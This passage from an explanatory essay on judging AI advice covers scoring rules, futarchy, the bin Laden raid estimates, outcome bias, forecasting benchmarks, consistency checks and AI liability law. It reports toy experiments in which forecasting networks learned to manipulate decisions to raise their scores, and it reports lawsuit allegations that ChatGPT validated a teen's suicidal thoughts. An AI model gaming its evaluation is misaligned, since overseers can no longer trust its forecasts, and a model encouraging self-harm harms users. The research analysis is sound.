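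Boeken and colleagues prove that if the decision may depend on the forecasts in any way, no ordinary scoring rule always makes honest forecasting the adviser's best strategy, even if every option always has some chance of being chosen. Randomizing is therefore not enough. The decision-maker also has to know each option's chance and divide the score by it, as in Chen and colleagues' scheme.

For decisions that people make many times, Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and how often the outcome occurs, with a correction for chance. An adviser who correctly forecasts 50% then scores no worse on average than one who correctly forecasts 25%, so an adviser gains nothing by steering people towards predictable options. But the method still doesn't penalise a false forecast for an option nobody takes. It also needs at least two results for each option it scores,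 so it can't score a decision that people make only once.

### Honest forecasts that mislead

Suppose a surgeon examines a scan that the AI hasn't seen and operates only on the fitter half of patients. Of the fit patients, 90% survive with the operation and 85% would survive without it. Of the frail patients, 60% survive without the operation and 50% would survive with it. An honest AI forecasts 90% survival if the surgeon operates and 60% if the surgeon doesn't, and both forecasts are correct. But a hospital that took the difference as the benefit of surgery might operate on everyone, and overall survival would fall from 75% to 70%.

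This is confounding again, and a proper scoring rule doesn't remove it. If the AI instead reported 70%, the true share of all patients who would survive the operation, it would score worse, because the surgeon operates only on fit patients.

The same problem is central to a long debate about futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to govern by conditional prediction markets. In one market, traders bet on how things will turn out if the government adopts a policy, and get their money back if it doesn't. In another, traders bet on what will happen without the policy. The government then chooses the option with the better forecast.

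*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the objection in 2015, and the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight revived it ten years later in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. In one of Dynomight's examples, traders think Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but have heard a rumour that the chair of its board wants to ruin him. If she fired him, the rumour would seem more likely to be true, and she might go on to damage the company. The traders would therefore expect a lower share price if she fired Musk, even though they think firing him would help.

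Hanson replies in *Decision Selection Bias* that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the market prices lack. Hanson proposes letting people with inside information trade and announcing when a decision is about to be made. Another remedy is to roll two dice and, if both show one, decide by flipping a coin. Prices that apply only when the coin is flipped aren't confounded, because the choice is then random.

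Dynomight also argued that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem, and gave an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads, and otherwise always lands tails. The market flips whichever coin has the higher price and pays $1 for heads, and traders who bet on the other coin get their money back. Coin A is the better choice, but if traders expect to learn which kind of coin B is, they should pay more for B than for A. They win if B always lands heads, and if it always lands tails, its price falls below A's and they get a refund.

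Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, set up this market, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Bailey's rules revealed coin B's type a day before the market closed. Before then, traders priced B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the final prices were right.

Dynomight then proposed a version in which the market is equally likely to close before or after coin B's type is revealed. Before the reveal, coin B should trade at about 74 cents. Even if it had only a 45% chance of always landing heads, it would trade at about 62 cents, and if the market closed early, coin B would be flipped instead of the better coin.

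In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices in both versions are badly biased. He says this happens because new information arrives after traders set prices but before the decision is made. His solution is to hold a market just before each moment when a decision is possible, with waiting as one of the options.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Hanson's remedies should work if the forecaster has all the information behind the decision, but Dynomight is right that it often doesn't. An AI adviser may be easier to inform fully than a crowd of traders, because a hospital can give it the whole file and ask for its forecasts immediately before the decision. But the file may be incomplete, and an AI trained on old records may have learned how patients fare when doctors choose the treatment, rather than how they would fare if the AI's forecasts decided it.

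### Only toy experiments so far

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Another network, with random settings, supplied the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker favoured actions with better forecasts. During training, Hudson deliberately let the forecasting networks improve their scores by influencing the decision.

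Networks trained for accuracy alone became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first but then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy and results both kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that networks had already learned. The version that used two slightly different forecasts from the same network did this faster and more fully than simply removing the incentive to manipulate.

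These results show that the flaw can emerge in training and that competition can prevent it, at least when researchers build in the incentive directly. None of the papers behind these schemes reports tests on a capable AI model. Boeken and colleagues' experiments used synthetic data, and Hudson lists more complex settings as future work.

Researchers could test a capable model on decisions where they can try every option afterwards. For example, a language model could forecast how much each of several changes would speed up a computer program, and a simulated manager would make the change with the largest forecast speedup. The researchers would train the model only on its score for that change, then try the other changes to see whether its forecasts for them had become less honest. They could repeat the training with two competing copies of the model to see whether competition helped.

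## Judging a single decision that cannot be repeated

Many important decisions happen only once, so nobody can try the other option, and there are no similar cases to average over. One example is the decision to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in May 2011, where American officials thought Osama bin Laden might be living. The president's advisers were people, not AI systems, but the case is useful because journalists later reported the advisers' probability estimates.

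### The search for bin Laden

Intelligence operatives reportedly found the compound by following a man they suspected was bin Laden's former courier. The evidence also fitted a house belonging to another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. In March, President Obama asked several advisers how likely it was that bin Laden lived there. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, report that the head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance as high as 95%, while Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most people at the meeting said about 80%, and some said 40% or even 30%.

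Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". Friedman and Zeckhauser say he concluded the odds were about fifty-fifty, though *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes that reading of his remarks. Friedman and Zeckhauser calculate that anyone who found estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% equally credible should have used the average, 69%. They would have given the lowest figure less weight, because it came from a "Red Team" whose job was to question the evidence.

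Suppose one adviser had put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 90% and another had put it at 40%. He was there, and the confident adviser had given that result a probability 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as high as the doubtful one had, a figure statisticians call a likelihood ratio. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right about the odds should now favour the confident adviser by 9 to 4, which still leaves a 31% chance that the doubtful one had judged the evidence better. If the compound had been empty, the result would have been more informative, favouring the doubtful adviser by 6 to 1.

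A scoring rule can't extract any more information from the event. The gap between the two advisers' logarithmic scores is the natural logarithm of 2.25, or about 0.81.

The result is an even poorer guide to whether the raid was a good decision. Obama could have bombed the compound or waited for more intelligence, and nobody knows how either would have turned out. The advisers' disagreement may not have mattered. If the raid was worth attempting whenever the chance was above 35%, an adviser who said 40% and one who said 95% both gave Obama a reason to go ahead.

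### How long a track record has to be

If one decision reveals so little, an evaluator might look at an adviser's record over many. Suppose an adviser with no skill is right a share p₀ of the time, and a better one is right a share p₁ of the time. At the error rates usual in medical trials, the number of decisions needed to tell them apart is about

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

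It takes about 190 decisions to tell an adviser who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 50% of the time. The same formula works for a comparison with a skilled human expert.

| Existing standard | New adviser | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Right 50% of the time | Right 60% of the time | 190 |
| Right 50% of the time | Right 55% of the time | 780 |
| Right 80% of the time | Right 90% of the time | 110 |
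| Right 80% of the time | Right 82% of the time | 3,100 |

A government that made ten comparable decisions a year would need 19 years to collect 190 of them. Shorter records are easy to misread. If twenty advisers chose their answers by flipping coins, about three would be right at least seven times out of ten, and people would probably seek their advice next. Friedman and Zeckhauser warn that decision-makers may judge an adviser on a handful of experiences that offer little basis for judgment.

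It takes fewer decisions to tell which of two advisers estimates probabilities better when their estimates are far apart. If the estimates were as far apart as 90% and 40% every time, and the same adviser was always right about the probability, four to six decisions would on average build up odds of 20 to 1 in that adviser's favour. It would take far more decisions if the advisers mostly agreed.

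The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent and that somebody can tell afterwards whether the advice was right. People can check a forecast such as "bin Laden is in the compound", but they usually can't check advice such as "raid now instead of waiting", because they never see what waiting would have led to.

### Why people read too much into results

People draw strong conclusions from single outcomes. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether they do so even when they know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. In the first of five experiments, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man. Success would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but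 8% of patients die from the operation. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, students rated the successful decisions 0.70 higher. Each student rated both versions of every case, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design probably understated the effect. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether results should count. Seven said no, but they also rated the successful decisions higher.

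Baron and Hershey looked for an explanation of the bias in a second experiment, with 41 students. When the result was good, students gave more weight to the arguments for a physician's decision to operate. They showed no such shift when the patient had made the decision, although the bias appeared there too.

The third experiment used gambles, where the result of the rejected option can be known. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated that choice at 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. So knowing the result of the rejected option doesn't stop luck from affecting people's judgments, because they then judge the choice by two chance results instead of one.

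In the fourth experiment, students predicted how competent physicians would be in future. The physicians made the decisions but didn't carry out the operations or tests. Students who had said results shouldn't affect this prediction still rated physicians 3.4 points higher out of 100 after a good result.

The fifth experiment is closest to choosing an adviser. In it, 111 students said whether they would let another student pick card decks for both of them, when each would get $20 for a red card. One deck was half red, and the composition of the other, the "mystery deck", was unknown. In one version, the other student drew from the mystery deck and then switched to the half-red deck. When both cards were red, 13 participants became more willing to let that student decide for them and one became less willing. When both were black, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the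 student who drew two black cards had chosen better, because a black card from the mystery deck is a reason to switch, while a red card is a reason to stay.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a larger gap than in the original study. Only 44 people said they should ignore the result, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 against 0.96). Most participants evidently thought it was fair to consider the result, which suggests that explaining the bias to them would not be enough to remove it.

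### The case for ignoring the result

A decision-maker can use only the information available at the time. Information that comes to light later could not have improved the choice, so praising or blaming someone based on it rewards or punishes luck. For example, a surgeon who is sued every time a reasonable operation fails has a reason to avoid operations that give patients their best chance.

The reasoning behind a decision also contains much more information than its result. The raid produced one fact about where bin Laden was. Before the raid, an evaluator with the intelligence file could have checked many things, such as whether the analysts had understood the courier's phone call correctly and how seriously they had considered the possibility that the man in the compound was a drug dealer.

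Judging a decision this way works best if the advisers write down their probabilities and evidence beforehand. Friedman and Zeckhauser would also have them state how far new information might move each estimate. There is good reason to wait if an adviser whose estimate is 60% expects another month of surveillance to move it to either 90% or 20%, but little reason if the adviser expects it to stay near 60%.

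Baron and Hershey allow some exceptions. When evaluators don't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of bad judgement. Evaluators have more reason to rely on that evidence if the decision-maker might misrepresent what they knew. Results can also improve the probability estimates people use in later, similar decisions.

A superhuman adviser falls under the exception, because people who can't follow its reasoning can't judge its advice any better than an evaluator who never saw the file. They can justifiably count the result, but it is weak evidence. Suppose half of such systems give advice that works 80% of the time, and the other half give advice that works 50% of the time. One success raises the chance that a system is in the better half from 50% to 62%, and one failure lowers it to 29%. Learning more requires testing the adviser on something other than the decision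 itself.

### Scoring forecasts on unrelated questions

An AI system can forecast thousands of elections, prices and wars in the time a committee takes to consider one decision, so it can build up a forecasting record without repeating any single decision. The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

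The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The website Metaculus runs contests between professional forecasters and AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance easily explains (p = 0.935), though four of the professionals beat every individual bot. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a separate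 Metaculus tournament in August.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges this weakness and plans a new round with superforecasters. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but the objection is fair. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests, where people and bots compete in the same season.

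Another objection, which matters more for unique decisions, is that a system could have looked excellent on many ForecastBench questions by copying the market price. Those questions come from prediction markets, and the benchmark gives forecasters the price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, of 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, 442 had done worse than the price they were shown and none had clearly beaten it. Obama's advisers could not have relied on copying, because nobody could have shown them a market price for bin Laden's whereabouts.

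Scoring would probably miss an adviser that is reliable on small matters and wrong on the decisive one. In a set of 1,000 questions, the worst possible mistake on one adds only 0.001 to the Brier score. Evaluators could score the high-stakes questions separately, but there are few of them. If an adviser has made 30 such forecasts without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be nearly 10%. The scored questions also have to resolve soon enough to be useful, but the effects of a war or a new constitution may take decades to appear.

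Decisions also depend on conditional forecasts. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at them. An excellent record on ordinary questions therefore doesn't establish that a system can compare a raid with an air strike, even if it has no incentive to misreport the option nobody takes.

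### Checking whether the answers fit together

Some errors can be detected without observing any outcome. A person who can't tell whether either of two answers is right may still see that they can't both be right. For example, a system that gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must, to be consistent, give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general test in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Evaluators find questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, ask the system each question separately, and look for answers that break the relation. A single violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one.

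Researchers tested whether Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person, evaluates equivalent positions consistently. Rotating or reflecting a position with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who is winning. But in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, it changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. When the researchers swapped the two players' positions in 400,000 boards from a chess database, changes that large occurred 0.01% of the time. But in one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black that lowered its own estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to 0%.

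A superhuman system can blunder on a single decision, and people who play much worse can sometimes catch the mistake. Greater strength helped only gradually, since giving Leela eight times as much search cut its failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. A search aimed at finding inconsistencies found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Before a major decision, evaluators would do better to question the system intensively about that decision than to rely on its average consistency elsewhere.

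*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applies ten such checks to forecasts. One of them could have been applied to the bin Laden raid. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine an analyst who thinks bin Laden is 80% likely to be in the compound if the courier is working for al-Qaeda again, and 40% likely if the analysts have misunderstood his phone call. The analyst finds the first possibility twice as credible as the second. The overall estimate must then be ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 40%, or about 67%. If an adviser had accepted all those figures and still said 95%, Obama could have known before the raid that the adviser's estimates were inconsistent.

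Paleka and colleagues found that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, often failed even simple consistency checks. In more than half of cases, when they asked it separately for the probabilities of an event and its opposite, its answers were at least as inconsistent as 50% and 60%. Across the models they tested, consistency on conditional probabilities correlated strongly with accuracy, at about 0.7 to 0.9. Consistency between an event and its opposite was a poor guide to accuracy, since the correlation was positive on one set of questions and negative on another. Paleka and colleagues note that part of the relationship arises because better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent.

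Making a system consistent doesn't necessarily make it accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of removing contradictions from forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search the news.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of ordering (such as World Cup and group stage) |
|---|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to a consistent set | 2.8% better | 100% fewer |
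| Use a language model without special training | 4.0% worse | 100% fewer |
| Train a model to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts | 9.3% better | 83% fewer |

The trained model was the most accurate even though it left some contradictions in place. Without access to the reasoning, its improvement in accuracy shrank to 2.7%. Contradictions seem most useful as a sign that some of the reasoning needs another look.

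Unlike scoring, consistency checks also work on forecasts for options nobody takes, which is a great advantage. But they can't detect answers that are wrong yet consistent with each other. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of their checks. An adviser that had misunderstood the courier's phone call and reasoned correctly from that mistake would be more dangerous. Its answers about the compound, the courier and the raid would all agree, so Obama would have had no contradiction to investigate.

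### Following the steps an adviser predicted

Political scientists who study a single event, such as the outbreak of a war, often use a method called process tracing. They work out what should have happened along the way if each explanation were true, then look for evidence that it did. Evaluators can do the same with an AI's advice, and they can ask for these predictions in advance.

Suppose a system recommends that a government guarantee the deposits at a failing bank. It predicts five events on the way to recovery, such as slower withdrawals within two days and new loans from other banks within a week. If the system is right about how the guarantee works, each event has an 80% chance. If the guarantee does nothing, each has a 40% chance. If all five happen, the likelihood ratio is 2⁵, or 32, compared with 2.25 for the raid. If four happen and one doesn't, the ratio is still about 5.

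Those figures assume that the events are independent once we know which account is right. If slower withdrawals automatically lead to the other four events, all five provide little more evidence than one, and the ratio is close to 2. Evaluators should therefore prefer predictions about different parts of the process, such as what depositors do and what foreign lenders do.

Process tracing is well suited to judging superhuman advice because nobody has to follow the reasoning behind the system's predictions. The system must make those predictions before the decision, with probabilities for what would happen under each option, because it's easy to tell a convincing story afterward about whatever happened.

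An adviser could still pass by predicting steps that would have occurred anyway. Evaluators can guard against this only for the alternatives they think of. If the central bank cut interest rates in the same week, withdrawals might have slowed for that reason, and evaluators whose only comparison was "the guarantee does nothing" would credit the guarantee. The adviser might also predict all five steps correctly but miss the effect that matters most. The guarantee might save the bank this year but encourage every other bank to take risks that cause a worse crisis in ten years. Some decisions also offer few steps to observe, such as the raid on bin Laden's compound, which was over in one night.

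### Replaying decisions in simulated worlds

In a simulated world, evaluators can see what would have happened under the other option. They save the game, change one decision and play on from the same point. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, used simulated worlds in its FOCUS program (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings) so that it could check people's counterfactual forecasts against a known answer.

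A correct conditional forecast can still be a poor guide to what a decision would cause, as in the example of firing Elon Musk. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations, to test AI systems. Researchers can compare games in which a change of government happened by itself with games in which they imposed it, then see which result the AI had forecast.

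Games are easy to repeat, so researchers can collect enough cases to judge a decision. To detect that a decision raises a civilization's chance of survival from 50% to 55%, they would need about 1,600 runs with the decision and 1,600 without it. For real-world decisions, experts suggested to Alexander that an AI could approximate a causal forecast by making a separate conditional forecast for every combination of relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which a machine could handle but a person could not. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works, and any circumstance left off the list can still confound the answer.

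Alexander thinks the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may be similar in Freeciv and in reality, in which case the game would give useful preliminary evidence. But a system might learn the game better than it learns the world. Waymo's simulations could rely on the laws of motion, while the designers of a strategy game have to invent rules for how governments and citizens behave. A system could forecast perfectly how a simulated neighbour responds to a cross-border raid and still be wrong about how Pakistan would respond.

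A test over thousands of ordinary games could also miss an adviser that fails only in a rare crisis. Researchers can look for such failures by building crises into the game, such as an ally suddenly changing sides. They can then play out every option and compare the results with the AI's advice. They can do this only for the kinds of crisis they have thought of.

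## How courts decide whether an AI system caused a harm

Once an injured person sues, a court must decide whether the defendant pays, even if the event happened only once and there is little evidence. A researcher who can't tell whether advice caused an outcome can instead say so and collect more data.

### The legal test

Courts usually begin with the "but for" test, under which a defendant caused a harm only if it wouldn't have happened without the defendant's conduct. The answer depends on what the court imagines in place of that conduct. For example, the girl whom a Waymo car hit in Santa Monica might not have been hit if the car had slowed down for the school, but she probably would have been if an attentive human had been driving at the same speed.

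A harm can have several but-for causes. Suppose an AI system recommends ten times the right dose, a nurse gives it without checking, and the patient dies. The patient would have lived if either the system or the nurse had got it right, so both caused the death. The but-for test doesn't work well when each of two causes is enough by itself. If two nurses separately give a patient a fatal overdose, the test implies that neither caused the death, because the patient would have died anyway. Courts generally make an exception for such cases.

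The standard of proof is how sure a court must be that the AI system caused the harm. In American and English civil cases, the court must find this more likely than not. Some countries, including Germany, normally require the judge to be convinced. The burden of proof determines who must meet that standard. It usually lies with the claimant, so if it seems equally likely that the system did or did not cause the harm, the claimant loses.

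### From relative risk to a probability of causation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the but-for test a mathematical counterpart, the probability of necessity (PN). Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as

PN = P(no harm without the action, given that the action and the harm both happened)

Suppose 3 in 1,000 users of a product suffer some harm, compared with 2 in 1,000 people who don't use it. The relative risk, RR, is 3/2, or 1.5. If nothing confounds the comparison and the product never prevents the harm, two of the three users would have suffered it anyway. The chance that the product caused any one user's harm is therefore one third. In general,

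PN = 1 − 1/RR

This exceeds 50% only if the relative risk is above 2, and Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used that figure as their criterion.

The criterion is all or nothing. Suppose 30 users have suffered the harm and the relative risk is 1.5, so the product caused ten of the cases. A court that relied on the statistics alone would still reject all 30 claims. At a relative risk of 3, it would accept all 30, although ten of the claimants would have suffered the harm anyway.

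### When the formula fails

If the product sometimes prevents the harm, 1 − 1/RR is only a minimum. Among 1,000 users, the product might have protected both of the people who would otherwise have come to harm and injured three others. The totals would look the same, but the product would have caused all three injuries. Writing p₁ for the risk with the product and p₀ for the risk without it, Tian and Pearl prove that

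max(0, 1 − p₀/p₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

Here the probability that the system caused the harm is between 33% and 100%. A relative risk above 2 is enough to show that causation is more likely than not, but a lower one doesn't disprove the claim.

The range can be useless for advice that helps on average. In the imaginary sepsis trial described at the beginning, 17.5% of patients died on the recommended treatment and 25% on the alternative. If a patient died on the recommended treatment, the probability that the treatment caused the death could be anything from 0 to 100%.

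Confounding creates a different problem, which Tian and Pearl illustrate with an invented lawsuit over the death of a man who took a drug. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 in the other group. The manufacturer argues that the increase is minor, and the simple formula gives a probability of only 12.5% that the drug caused the death. The plaintiff replies that the trial doesn't represent people who choose to take the drug, and produces records of ordinary use in which 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. The manufacturer objects that such records may be badly biased.

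Based on the trial, 14 in 1,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug, or 28 of the 2,000 people in the records. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so both users who died would have lived without the drug. Together, the two sets of data therefore put the probability of necessity at 100%.

The general result uses four shares of the population. Let h be the share who suffer the harm as things stand, h₀ the share who would suffer it if nobody used the product, u the share who used it and suffered the harm, and s the share who did neither. Then

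(h − h₀)/u ≤ PN ≤ (1 − h₀ − s)/u

where anything below 0 counts as 0 and anything above 1 counts as 1. The trial supplies h₀ and the records supply the rest.

Tian and Pearl made up their numbers to illustrate the point, and a small change in them would overturn the conclusion. If 15 people per 1,000 had died in the trial's comparison group instead of 14, the expected number of deaths without the drug would be 30. Two users would then have died without it. They might be the two who did die, or two others whom the drug saved, so the probability that the drug caused a user's death could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

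A sound group average may not settle an individual case. Suppose a product raises the rate of a harm from 2 to 3 per 1,000 among 10,000 users, but the whole increase is among the 1,000 users under 18. The number of adults harmed stays at 18, while the number of minors harmed rises from 2 to 12. The average gives every claimant a one-third probability that the product caused their harm, but if the product never prevents the harm, the correct probability is 83% for a minor and 0 for an adult.

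*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows how data on people's characteristics can narrow the Tian-Pearl bounds. Partial knowledge of how the causes are connected can also narrow them, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026). But lawyers can argue about which characteristics matter, and risk estimates for narrower groups are based on fewer people.

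### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces its Product Liability Directive of 1985. It applies to products that companies first supply in the EU from December 9, 2026, whether or not they charge for them, and the old rules still govern products already on the market by then. The new directive counts software as a product, which the 1985 directive doesn't mention, but exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business.

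Each country has to pass its own law to put the directive into effect, and some are late. As of December 4, Austria's government had not sent its bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. Someone who only loses money by following an AI system's investment advice can't claim under it.

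Claimants have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but they don't have to prove that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The but-for test therefore naturally compares the product with the same product without the defect, rather than with no product at all. For example, a sepsis alert that saves many lives could still have caused one patient's death if a bug hid that patient's warning.

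Much of the evidence about a defect may be on the company's servers. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present technical material in an easily understood form.

In some situations the court also presumes part of the claim, unless the company proves otherwise.

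| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
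| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The presumption for excessively difficult cases matters most for AI, because the directive lists technical or scientific complexity as a reason for the difficulty. The claimant must also show that a defect or causal link is "likely", but the directive doesn't specify how likely. If the word means more likely than not, the presumption helps claimants little in countries whose courts already use that standard, but a great deal where the judge has to be convinced.

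### Claimants' and manufacturers' arguments

The case for helping claimants is that companies know more and can spend more. According to the legal directory Chambers, injured consumers have long struggled against manufacturers for these reasons. A patient's family may have only a medical chart, while the company has the test results and the system's logs. The company also decides how much to test and what to record, so it has a reason to collect better evidence if courts count doubt against it.

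Manufacturers can object that if they have to disprove causation, they may have to pay for harm they didn't cause. It is no easier for a company to prove that a patient would have died anyway than for the family to prove that the patient would have lived, because neither can observe what would have happened if the AI system had decided differently.

Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better version exists. A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, although countries may remove this defence. The injured person's own fault can reduce the compensation. But a company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability, and it can't reduce what it owes by blaming a doctor who followed its system's advice.

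If the advice is superhuman, either side could be unable to prove its case. When no expert can follow the system's reasons, the claimant faces excessive difficulties, but may also find no expert who can say that a defect was likely. If the court does apply the presumption, the company may find no expert who can rebut it. A clinical trial in which the advice saved lives would help the company argue that its product was safe, but couldn't show that the advice didn't kill the patient in this case.

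### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Product liability doesn't cover everyone who might be responsible, such as a business that uses a sound AI system carelessly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on a defendant's fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that this fault caused what the AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

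Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to bring it back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a law that would also cover the testing and development of AI. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), another Socialist, Brando Benifei, discussed how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies that build and supply a system. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, said the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, was already a full rulebook.

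The AI Act sets rules for companies to follow before anything goes wrong, but it doesn't compensate people who are harmed. It could still help them in court, because a court can presume that a product was defective if it didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement. Stanciuc reports that legislators have recently cut back the act and delayed a core part of it, which may make some product liability claims harder to prove.

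### A lawsuit over chatbot conversations

In the United States, claimants generally have to prove causation. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked with ChatGPT for months. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), says the complaint alleges that the chatbot made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

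OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its court filing that Adam had told the chatbot about significant risk factors dating from several years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI also argues that misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, as TechSpot reports.

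These facts, if true, wouldn't settle the but-for question. Earlier risk factors make it more plausible that Adam would have died even without the chatbot, but people already at risk may also be more affected by what a chatbot tells them, and a death can have more than one but-for cause. The logs record what ChatGPT wrote and how Adam responded, but not what he would have done without those conversations or with a chatbot that had ended them. Comparing users with non-users would help little, because people who discuss suicidal thoughts with a chatbot differ from those who don't.

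The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' case among several against OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge agreed in February to coordinate 12 such suits. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 by December 1, now before Judge Ethan Schulman. The parties are still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service, which would shield the company from strict product liability. No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death.

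The new EU rules treat software as a product, but a claimant in a similar case would still have to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the death. A legal presumption, if one applied, would help the claimant do this.

### Who bears the uncertainty

A presumption of causation determines who loses when the cause is uncertain, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty. Suppose 30 patients suffer a harm typical of a defect in a medical AI system. The defect caused ten of the injuries, but nobody can tell which ten. If each patient must prove causation, none can, so the company pays nothing and the ten people its product harmed go uncompensated. If the court presumes causation and the company can't rebut it, the company pays all 30, including 20 who would have suffered the harm anyway. Disclosure might help the court identify some of the ten.
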